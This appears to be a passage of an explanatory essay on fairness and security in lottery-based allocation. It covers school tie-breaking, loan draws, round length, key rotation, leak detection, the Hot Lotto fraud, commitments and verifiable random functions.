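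School systems have long faced this choice. Many ask families to rank schools and use a lottery to decide between children with equal priority. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of the research, distinguishes *single tie-breaking*, where one lottery ranks all children for every school, from *multiple tie-breaking*, where each school has its own lottery. Multiple tie-breaking is equivalent to including the school's name in the context label that goes into the hash.

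Separate lotteries can leave two children wanting to swap places. Suppose schools A and B have one place each. Ana prefers A, Ben prefers B, and Cem wants only A. The lottery at A ranks Ben first, Cem second and Ana third, while the lottery at B ranks Ana ahead of Ben. Most large systems use *deferred acceptance*, in which schools provisionally keep their highest-ranked applicants and rejected applicants apply to their next choice. School A keeps Cem and rejects Ana. She applies to B and displaces Ben, who applies to A and displaces Cem. Ana ends up at B and Ben at A, although each prefers the other's school.

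With one number per child this cannot happen, because whichever of Ana and Ben had the better number would rank higher at both schools. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) cites a more general result by Ashlagi and Nikzad that when there are fewer places than children and preferences are random, a single lottery very probably gives more children one of their top choices than separate lotteries at each school would. This holds however many choices count as "top". The result assumes one place per school and no priority groups.

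When each child has a single random number, a bad one counts against them at every school. Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026), in *Rules, Choice, and Chance*, simulated high-school admissions in New York, which uses this system. Among the tenth of children with the best numbers, 1.5% got no place and 71.8% got their first choice. Among the tenth with the worst numbers, 44.1% got no place and 13.3% got their first choice. In Chile, which draws separately for each school, the share who got their first choice fell by only 16 percentage points from the luckiest tenth to the unluckiest.

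The two systems differ in many other ways, and the researchers had to reconstruct New York families' preferences from published totals. The better evidence comes from Chile alone, where they used families' actual lists. There, replacing the separate lotteries with a single one made results depend more on luck.

Separate draws also favour people who apply widely. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite a study by Arnosti in which children with short lists were more likely to get a place under a single lottery, and those with long lists under separate ones. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a job market in which each firm could hire one person. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. When all firms used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely. Applicants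 who got a job also tended to get a job they liked better when firms used the same model, because those it favoured had several offers to choose from.

For schools, the choice between one shared draw and separate draws depends on whether the authority cares more about giving children their first choices or about protecting children who draw badly. Separate draws seem clearly better for independent lenders, since one borrower's unused approvals don't pass to anyone else.

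### How long a round should last

A permanent draw has the same effect over time that a shared draw has across lenders. Under a permanent draw, an applicant whose acceptance probability stays at 0.2 has a 0.2 chance of ever being accepted, whether she applies in one round or five. With a new draw each round, her chance of at least one acceptance in five rounds is $1-0.8^5$, or about 0.67.

The damage grows when one success leads to others, which Jain and colleagues discuss as *patterned inequality*. Suppose repaying a first loan raises a borrower's acceptance probability from 0.2 to 0.5. With a permanent draw, 20% of people get a loan in all five rounds and 80% never get one. The 80% include people with draws between 0.2 and 0.5, who would have been approved every time after a first loan. With a new draw in each round, 67% get at least one loan and the average rises from 1 loan per person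 to about 1.5, although early winners still do better than others.

Short rounds, however, bring back the problem of repeated attempts. If a round lasts $L$ months and the applicant needs the loan for $T$ months, she gets about $T/L$ draws, and her chance of at least one yes is about

$$1-(1-p)^{T/L}.$$

The table assumes that $p$ is 0.2 and that she applies at the start of every round.

| Length of round | Chance within one year | Chance within five years | Average wait for a yes |
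|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.93 | above 0.99 | 4 months |
| Three months | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1 year |
| One year | 0.20 | 0.67 | 4 years |
| Five years | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20 years |
| Permanent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% never get one |

With three-month rounds, someone with a 0.2 chance per draw who applies all year is about as likely to succeed as someone with a 0.6 chance who applies once. With five-year rounds, reapplying hardly helps, but an unlucky person may have to wait for decades.

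The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, which Jain and colleagues use, can help choose a length between these extremes. Broome holds that when several people have a claim to something only one can have, a lottery gives each of them a chance of getting it as a substitute for the thing itself. People with stronger claims should get better chances, but those with weaker claims should still get some chance.

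A permanent draw gives each applicant only one chance. If she is refused when her probability of approval is 0.2, she has no chance in later rounds unless her case improves, while a newcomer with an identical case still has a 0.2 chance. This is unfair if each round distributes something new. A research funder has a new budget every year, so last year's lottery did not settle anyone's claim to this year's money. But a bank that receives the same loan application again a week later has already given the applicant her chance.

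A round should last until the institution has a new supply of whatever it distributes, as in the annual visa selection. Where the supply has no natural period, a round could last about as long as the need usually does, which for a car loan might be six months or a year.

An unlucky draw can hurt an applicant in later decisions if later models count the refusal against her. Suppose a fairly strong applicant has an acceptance probability of 0.7 and is refused because her draw is 0.8. If the refusal goes into her credit file and lowers her probability to 0.5 next time, the same draw hurts her twice. Institutions should keep refusals out of the data they use to compute $p$.

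New draws can also harm people who were lucky. If a benefit needs renewing every year and the recipient's acceptance probability $p$ stays at 0.7, a new draw each time leaves a $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$ chance of keeping it through four renewals. A renewal should instead reuse the label of the round in which the person first succeeded, so that the recipient loses the benefit only if $p$ falls to or below the original draw.

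The institution must also decide when rounds begin. If rounds follow the calendar year, someone refused on 30 December can try again with a new draw three days later. Starting each person's round with their first application prevents this, but the institution has to store that date. Replacing the secret key also renews everyone's draw, whatever the label contains.

### What applicants learn from a refusal

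An applicant refused at an acceptance probability of 0.4 has a draw of at least 0.4, so she can't succeed with any application at 0.4 or below until the round ends. The institution can truthfully tell her that reapplying with the same case before then is pointless, which saves both sides work.

If she improves her case to 0.45, her chance in the current round is only about 0.08, which may discourage small improvements. In the next round, the same improvement raises her chance from 0.40 to 0.45.

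Applicants can also use the answers to find where refusals turn into approvals. Suppose a bank's acceptance probability falls steadily with the size of the loan, from 0.9 for \$5,000 to 0.3 for \$20,000, and the applicant's draw is 0.62. She knows neither the probabilities nor her draw. The bank refuses her request for \$20,000 but approves \$10,000. Instead of signing, she keeps applying, and the bank refuses \$15,000 and \$12,500 but approves \$11,250. After five applications she knows her limit to within \$1,250, and each further application halves that range.

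This is mostly harmless when the applicant changes something real, such as asking for a smaller loan, which is less risky for the bank. It is more worrying when she changes only what she claims, because she could raise her stated salary by \$1,000 at a time until she finds the smallest lie that works. Strict cut-offs have the same weakness. The institution can limit the number of applications per round and check the facts that affect $p$ most.

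If several lenders share a draw, an applicant can use what she learns about it at one lender when she applies to another. If a small online lender refused her at 0.4, she would know not to apply to her bank until her case there was stronger than 0.4. Giving each lender a separate draw prevents this.

Since 2022, New York City has told families their child's lottery number before applications are due, partly to comply with freedom of information law (Naghizadeh and Wang, 2026, *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*). Families respond to the information. One mother in Manhattan, for example, moved more desirable schools to the top of her list after learning that her daughter had a good number.

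Earlier theory suggested that revealing the numbers would always increase the share of children who get a place. Suppose schools A and B have one place each, and two children who both prefer A can each apply to only one school. If they know their numbers, the child with the worse number applies to B and both get a place. If they don't, both may apply to A, and one gets no place.

Naghizadeh and Wang show that this conclusion depends on all children ranking the schools in the same order. If their rankings differ, revealing the numbers can raise or lower the share who get a place. Even if their rankings match, revealing the numbers can make children worse off overall, because some care much more than others about which school they get. Suppose the first of two children slightly prefers A, the second strongly prefers it, and most applicants are like the second. If the first child doesn't know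 her number, she does better to apply to B, where she expects less competition, and both children are satisfied. If she learns that her number is the better one, she takes A for a small gain, and the second child loses a great deal. Telling children only the range their number falls in can be better or worse than telling them the exact number or telling them nothing.

These results come from a simplified model, mainly a version in which each child lists a single school. They matter for fixed draws only where applicants compete for places. When each lender compares an applicant's draw with her own acceptance probability, one applicant's knowledge of her draw doesn't reduce another's chance of acceptance.

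### Shifting the draw between rounds

A third option, besides keeping a draw or replacing it, is to shift it a little over time. Statistical offices have long done this with each firm's random number to spread the work of answering surveys among firms.

*SAMU* (Ohlsson, 1992) describes the sampling system at Statistics Sweden, which gives each business on the register a *permanent random number* between 0 and 1. A survey's sample consists of the firms whose numbers come next after a fixed starting point, up to the required sample size. The next year's survey uses the same starting point, so most of the same firms take part again, which makes changes over time easier to measure. A different survey can use a different starting point to get mostly different firms. Changing the starting point works rather like changing a context label, except that the two samples overlap less than the independent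 selections that different labels would produce.

To give firms a rest from surveys, the system randomly divides them into five groups and shifts the random numbers in one group by 0.10 each year. A small firm whose chance of selection is well below 0.10 is very likely to leave a survey within five years. Shifting every number by 0.02 a year would have been simpler, but firms with different chances of selection would have stayed in a survey for very different lengths of time.

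The office wanted a fifth of the firms in its samples to rotate out each year, but only about 15% of the smallest firms and 2% of those with 20 to 49 employees left without landing in another survey. Surveys need such a large share of the firms in some groups that shifting their random numbers cannot keep them all out of the samples. Similarly, a new draw would rarely change the decision for an applicant whose probability is close to 0 or 1.

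A newer method spreads the burden more evenly. *A widely applicable sampling method for spreading the survey burden* (Boonstra and Smeets, 2026) tests a system for Statistics Netherlands that moves firms to the back of the queue after a survey selects them. In a simulation of 60 surveys that each took 10% of firms, the average firm took part six times. Independent draws gave a standard deviation of 2.33, so some firms took part ten times or more. The queue reduced it to about 0.2, so nearly every firm took part six times.

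An institution could use the same idea for applicants by adding 0.2 to each draw at the start of every round and subtracting 1 when the result reaches 1. Every applicant with an acceptance probability of 0.2 would then succeed in exactly one round out of five. The institution would still accept 20% of applicants in each round, because shifting uniformly distributed numbers this way leaves them uniform. Similarly, if ten lenders computed their draws from one common number, each with a shift 0.1 larger than the last, every applicant with a probability of 0.2 would get exactly two approvals.

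Applicants gain even more from persistence with shifted draws than with new ones. Over five rounds the chance of at least one yes is 1 instead of 0.67, and someone who has failed four times knows that the next attempt will succeed. This suits things people ought to take in turn, such as subsidised holiday places, but not loans. The size of the shift also matters. With a shift of 0.2, draws return to their starting values after five rounds, so half of all applicants with an acceptance probability of 0.1 would never succeed. With a shift of 0.1, each of them would succeed once in ten rounds.

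## The secret key: custody, rotation and leaks

Organisations usually replace secret keys on a schedule, a practice called *key rotation*, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. With fixed draws, a new key also gives every applicant a new draw, so rotating at the wrong time can do more damage than most key thefts.

### What a new key does in the middle of a round

Suppose 10,000 people apply, each with an acceptance probability of 0.2, and the system accepts 2,000 of them. Halfway through the round, an administrator installs a new key. If all 8,000 refused applicants apply again, each has another 0.2 chance of acceptance, and about 1,600 succeed. The system has then accepted about 3,600 people, as many as if everyone had been given two draws from the start.

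If the administrator reruns all 10,000 cases under the new key, the number of approvals stays near 2,000, but most of them go to different people. Only a fifth of the people approved the first time draw below 0.2 again. The other 1,600 lose their approvals, and about 1,600 people who had been refused are now approved.

Rotating the key monthly during a one-year round would in effect split the round into twelve one-month rounds. This could easily happen by accident if the IT department rotates all its keys automatically. Losing the key has the same effect as replacing it, unless the institution has stored the draws. The institution therefore needs backup copies of the key, although each copy is another that could be stolen.

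### How long to keep a key

HMAC keys are normally used to authenticate messages. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of NIST's guidance, recommends using such a key to compute new authentication codes for no more than two years. The organisation may then keep the key for up to three more years to check old codes. The draft describes its suggested lifetimes as rough guidelines. The main concern is someone gaining access to the key, which becomes more likely over time, rather than the cryptography failing.

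For fixed draws, the two-year limit would cover draws for new applicants, and the three further years would cover appeals and audits. Application rounds of a year or less fit easily within these limits, but a permanent draw doesn't unless the institution stores each person's draw when they first apply.

Appeals need the original draw. Suppose the system refuses an applicant at an acceptance probability of 0.2, and an official later finds that it overlooked a payslip and should have used 0.5. Her original draw is at least 0.2, so keeping it gives her a $(0.5-0.2)/0.8 = 0.375$ chance of acceptance after the correction. A new draw would give her a 0.5 chance. It would also give her a 0.2 chance even if the official found no mistake, so every refused applicant would have a reason to appeal.

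A stored draw is enough for an appeal, but an auditor needs the old key to check that nobody has altered the stored value. Before destroying a key, the institution can have an auditor recompute all the draws and sign the list. It can then use the signed list in appeals and lawsuits that outlast the key.

### Rotating the key without a re-roll

The simplest method is to change the key only between rounds, when everyone is due a new draw anyway. If each person's round starts with their first application, rounds end on different dates, so the old and new keys have to be in use at the same time. With one-year rounds and a new key every January, someone who first applies in November 2026 keeps the 2026 key until November 2027.

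The institution can also derive a key for each round from a single *master key*. HKDF, which Krawczyk and Eronen (2010), in *Extract-and-Expand HKDF*, built from HMAC, turns one secret into several strong keys. Its second step can produce the key for a round of car loans as

$$K_{2026} = \mathrm{HMAC}(M,\ \text{"car loans, 2026"} \,\|\, 01),$$

where $M$ is the master key and 01 is a counter byte. The servers receive only $K_{2026}$, while $M$ stays offline. Someone who steals $K_{2026}$ can't work back to $M$ or compute the key for 2027. If the institution used one key for every round and changed only the context label, a thief could compute everyone's draws for future rounds too.

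An institution that keeps a master key does not need to store old round keys, because it can recompute them. This also means that deleting a round key achieves little while the master key exists. Barker and Barker suggest that a master key might suitably be used for about a year, depending on how the organisation uses it. A master key that serves for ten annual rounds therefore needs much better protection than the round keys.

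A third method is to record a *key version* with each case. The institution can then introduce a new key at any time for first-time applicants, while everyone else keeps the old one. First-time applicants have no earlier draw for the new key to change. The system has to look up each returning applicant's key version, and the old key stays in use until the last case under it closes.

A dishonest clerk who can change the key version on a file could also give a refused friend more draws. With five versions and a 0.2 chance of acceptance under each, the friend has a 0.59 chance of being accepted under at least one of the other four. The software should set the version from the date of the first application and block manual changes.

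The last method is to save the draws before retiring the key. The system computes and stores the draw of everyone who has applied in the current round, including those who were refused and may reapply, and uses the new key for everyone else. Each entry needs about 40 bytes, 8 for the draw and 32 for a keyed hash of the identifier, so 10,000 applicants need about 400 kilobytes. This method has the same drawbacks as any table of stored draws.

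| Method | What the institution stores | What a theft exposes |
|---|---|---|
| New key between rounds | The current key, and old keys until appeals end | Every draw in the stolen key's round |
| Round keys from a master key | One master key | One round for a stolen round key, every round for a stolen master key |
| Key version with each case | Several keys, and a version number for each person | Draws under the stolen version, including newcomers' draws if it is the current one |
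| Saved draws, then a new key | A table of draws and the new key | Past applicants' draws from the table, newcomers' draws from the key |

A master key kept offline is probably the best choice for a system with annual rounds. Saving the draws is more useful in an emergency, because the institution can then stop using a key within hours.

### What a thief can do with the key

A person who knows the key and the message format, and who has access to several identities, can choose the luckiest one before applying. If she has $k$ identities, all their draws exceed $x$ with probability $(1-x)^k$, so the expected lowest draw is

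$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^k\,dx = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If an applicant has the key and can choose among four identities, her lowest draw averages 0.2. With nine identities, it averages 0.1. Her chance of having at least one draw below $p$ is the same as if she applied under every identity, but she submits only one application, so a limit on applications doesn't stop her and a search for her photograph in other files finds nothing. If a seller shows her the passport numbers before she pays, she can buy only the one with the lowest draw.

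A criminal with a list of 10,000 stolen identities would find about 100 with draws below 0.01. The system would approve even a very weak application under any of these, as long as the model gave it an acceptance probability of at least 0.01.

The thief can sell draws one at a time without handing over the key. An applicant who learns that her draw is 0.23 knows that she only has to raise her acceptance probability above 0.23, honestly or dishonestly. Someone whose draw is 0.95 may decide not to apply, because she would need a probability above 0.95 to be accepted.

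### Detecting a leak

The draws of first-time applicants should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If people with a leaked key apply only when their draws are low, there will be too many low draws. A test for this should exclude returning applicants, because those who were refused have higher draws than average.

Of 10,000 first-time applicants, about 2,000 should have draws below 0.2, with a standard deviation of 40. If 200 of them applied because they knew their draws were below 0.2, the expected count rises to 2,160, which is four standard deviations above 2,000. If only 20 did so, the expected count rises by 16, and the test would almost certainly miss them.

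Testing smaller groups can reveal a leak that affects only a few people. If one broker submits applications for 50 clients, about 10 should have draws below 0.2. If 30 do, the broker very probably knows the draws. Counting very low draws can also reveal a leak. Only about 100 of the 10,000 applicants should have draws below 0.01, so 50 extra would stand out.

Another way to detect misuse is to keep the key in a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that computes HMACs without releasing the key. An insider then has to request each draw from the device. If the log contains 60,000 requests for 10,000 applications, someone has probably been looking up other people's draws.

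### Whether to redraw after a leak

As soon as the institution discovers a leak, it should save the draws of everyone who has already applied and use a new key for new applicants. It should not announce the change beforehand, because people who know their draws under the old key will apply immediately if those draws are favorable and wait for the new key if they are not.

Existing decisions are harder to deal with. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 applicants used the leaked key and all 20 were accepted at a probability of 0.2. About 16 of them would have been refused without it. A redraw would take approvals from about 16 cheats and nearly 1,600 honest people, and about four cheats would be accepted again by chance. Here it seems better to investigate suspicious approvals individually and let the rest stand.

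A redraw is easier to justify if hundreds of people used the key or if the institution hasn't yet announced any results, and the law may require one. The US State Department redrew its diversity visa lottery, which distributes visas to people from countries with few recent immigrants, because of a programming error rather than a leak. In May 2011 it withdrew the results for fiscal 2012 because 90% of the winners came from the first two days of a 30-day registration period, CBS News reported, and it drew again from the same entries.

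About 22,000 people believed they had won, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US State Department Diversity Lottery Fiasco Root Causes Explained*. In the 12 days after they received the news, some paid filing fees or got married, the Immigration Policy Center reported. The State Department's inspector general acknowledged the stress this caused in *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (Geisel, 2011).

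Some of the first winners sued to keep their places and lost, because the law requires a strictly random order. The D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court, expressed sympathy but found no legal basis for enforcing the result of an unlawful lottery. But no similar law would normally force a lender to redraw if its key leaked.

### The Hot Lotto fraud

People who run a random selection can cheat more easily than outsiders. Eddie Tipton was the security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association. According to Fortune's *Lottery probe expands* (2015), 37 American states and territories used the association's random number generators. Tipton installed code in generators he supplied to several states, which let him predict the winning numbers. The Gazette (2017) calls his scheme the largest lottery fraud in American history.

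Tipton gave numbers to his brother and others, who claimed the prizes. The Gazette links the brother to a \$568,990 prize in Colorado in 2005 and Tipton to a \$783,257 prize in Wisconsin. The scheme was discovered only after someone tried to collect \$16.5 million on a ticket for the December 2010 Hot Lotto game. Police arrested Tipton in 2015, about ten years after the Colorado prize.

It was difficult to prove that the lottery security chief had tampered with the random number generator. Prosecutors said he had used a program that deleted itself. The first conviction, in July 2015, depended on circumstantial evidence and a blurry video of a man buying the ticket, and his lawyer said there was no evidence that he had altered the computers. Investigators later recovered a generator from Wisconsin that contained the added code, according to ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and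 his brother, an ex-judge, charged*.

Tipton pleaded guilty in June 2017 and received a prison sentence of up to 25 years. He, his brother and a third man also had to repay \$2.2 million in prizes from four states, according to FOX6's *Mastermind of lottery fraud admits he rigged jackpots*. His lawyer, quoted in Bitdefender's *Man gets 25 years in prison for Iowa lottery fraud*, called the lack of interest in examining the program "kind of alarming". He was defending his client, but the criticism seems fair.

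With a keyed hash, an auditor who recomputes the draws on a separate computer would notice this kind of tampering. The auditor must write or choose the program for this check independently, because a copy of the institution's program would produce the same fraudulent draws.

### Choosing the key to favour someone

An insider who chooses the key can favour a friend without altering the software. He can generate random keys, compute the friend's draw under each, and stop when the draw falls below her acceptance probability $p$. This takes $1/p$ keys on average, or five if $p$ is 0.2. To favour $m$ people who each have acceptance probability $p$, he needs about $1/p^m$ keys.

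| Acceptance probability | One person | Three people | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 keys | 8 keys | 32 keys |
| 0.20 | 5 keys | 125 keys | 3,125 keys |
| 0.05 | 20 keys | 8,000 keys | 3.2 million keys |

A laptop can test 3.2 million keys in seconds, so whoever chooses the key could search for one that favors particular applicants. An auditor who recomputes the draws will find nothing wrong, because the software works correctly and everyone else's draws are still random. The institution therefore has to show how it chose the key.

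One partial solution is a *commitment*. Before applications open, the institution publishes the SHA-256 hash of its 32-byte key. The hash doesn't reveal the key, because there are too many possible keys to try. After the round, an auditor hashes the key and compares the result with the published value. A match shows that the institution hasn't replaced the key, but not that it chose the key at random, since an insider could have tried a hundred keys before publishing the hash.

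To prevent this, the institution can combine its secret with a public random number that appears after the commitment:

1. It generates a secret and publishes the secret's hash.
2. It announces which future public numbers it will use, such as the results of three state lotteries on a particular date, and how it will write them down.
3. After the lotteries, it computes the key from its secret and the results.
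4. It opens the round.

Thomson (2023) proposed a very similar method in *A Verifiable Random Selection Process*, a proposal that has since expired. It was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and selects ten members of its nominating committee at random from volunteers. The organiser commits to a secret, combines it with later lottery results through HKDF, then computes a number for each candidate's name and sorts the numbers. Adding or removing a candidate doesn't change anyone else's number, because each number depends only on the candidate's name, the secret and the lottery results.

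*Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes an earlier IETF method that uses announced public sources, such as lottery results, and no secret. Anyone can check the result, and the method works well when the list of candidates is already final. A lender that takes applications all year also needs a secret, because otherwise applicants could compute their draws from the lottery results.

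According to Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, people must be able to verify the seed but not predict it in advance, and no one who might want to cheat should be able to control it. Thomson estimates that three or four lotteries provide enough randomness. The Hot Lotto fraud is another reason to use several, since someone who can predict one lottery still won't know the others. The institution could also use a *randomness beacon*, a service that regularly publishes new random numbers. Science News' *There's no cheating this random number generator* describes one that splits the work among several institutions, so users don't have to trust any single one.

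Under this procedure, the insider can still compute every draw once the lottery results are out and tell a friend with two passports which one to use. He can also claim to have lost the secret if he dislikes the result. If the institution then starts again, his friend's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.36. Giving a sealed backup of the secret to an outside body before the lotteries removes that excuse.

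### Splitting the key

The institution can divide the key between two people so that neither can use it alone. It picks a random string $K_1$ as long as the key $K$ and sets $K_2 = K \oplus K_1$. Each string looks random on its own, and the exclusive-or of the two gives $K$. A more elaborate method, secret sharing, can require any three of five holders to recover the key, so the key survives the loss of one or two shares.

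The holders can replace their shares without changing anyone's draw. They choose a random string $R$ and change the shares to $K_1 \oplus R$ and $K_2 \oplus R$, which still combine to give $K$. A thief who stole $K_1$ before the change and steals the second share after it can't recover the key. This gives some of the benefit of rotation, but it doesn't help if someone has already copied the whole key.

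The weak point is the computer that combines the shares, because it holds the full key while it computes draws. The institution can avoid this by asking an outside body, such as an ombudsman, to compute part of each draw. The two organisations use separate keys to compute $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the final draw is

$$u = (u_1 + u_2) \bmod 1,$$

which means adding the two and subtracting 1 if the sum is 1 or more. If $u_1$ is 0.70 and $u_2$ is 0.55, the draw is 0.25. As long as one of the keys is random and secret, the other organisation can't predict or steer the result. Both have to commit to their keys before either reveals anything, or the second could choose its key to suit the first. They must also both be online for every application, and nothing proves that they haven't shared their keys.

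### Proving a single draw

An applicant may want evidence that the institution computed her draw correctly. With HMAC, the only direct proof is to reveal the key, which would expose everyone else's draw. A *verifiable random function* (VRF) avoids this problem. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (Goldberg, 2022) describes it as the public-key version of a keyed hash. Only the holder of the private key can compute the output, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

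The institution publishes its public key before the round opens. For each applicant, it uses the private key to compute an output and a proof from the same message that would have gone into HMAC. It converts the output to a draw as before and sends the applicant the message, output and proof. Her software checks them against the public key.

*Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, a specification from the Internet Research Task Force, defines a property called *full uniqueness*, which means that nobody can feasibly find a public key, an input and two valid proofs that give different outputs. With such a VRF, the public key fixes each applicant's draw, and everyone can see if the key is replaced. The institution must also publish the permitted context labels, because uniqueness applies only to identical inputs. An official who could change the label "2026" to "2026b" could give a friend another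 draw with a valid proof.

A VRF doesn't prove that the institution chose its private key at random. The insider can test five private keys as easily as five HMAC keys. An earlier draft, IRTF's *VRF* (2021), guarantees random-looking outputs only if the key was generated in a trustworthy way. Some VRFs protect against a maliciously chosen key, but this doesn't help when the insider already knows his friend's passport number, because he can compute her draw under each key before he picks one. The institution can reduce this risk by generating the private key from the committed secret and later lottery results.

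Anyone with the private key can also compute everyone's draw in advance, so the key needs the same protection as an HMAC key. Applicants learn their draws from the proofs, so someone with two unlinked identities can make a small request under each to find out which has the better draw.

The proof also doesn't cover the acceptance probability. An official who can't change a friend's draw of 0.62 can still help her by raising her acceptance probability from 0.3 to 0.65, and the proof will still be valid.
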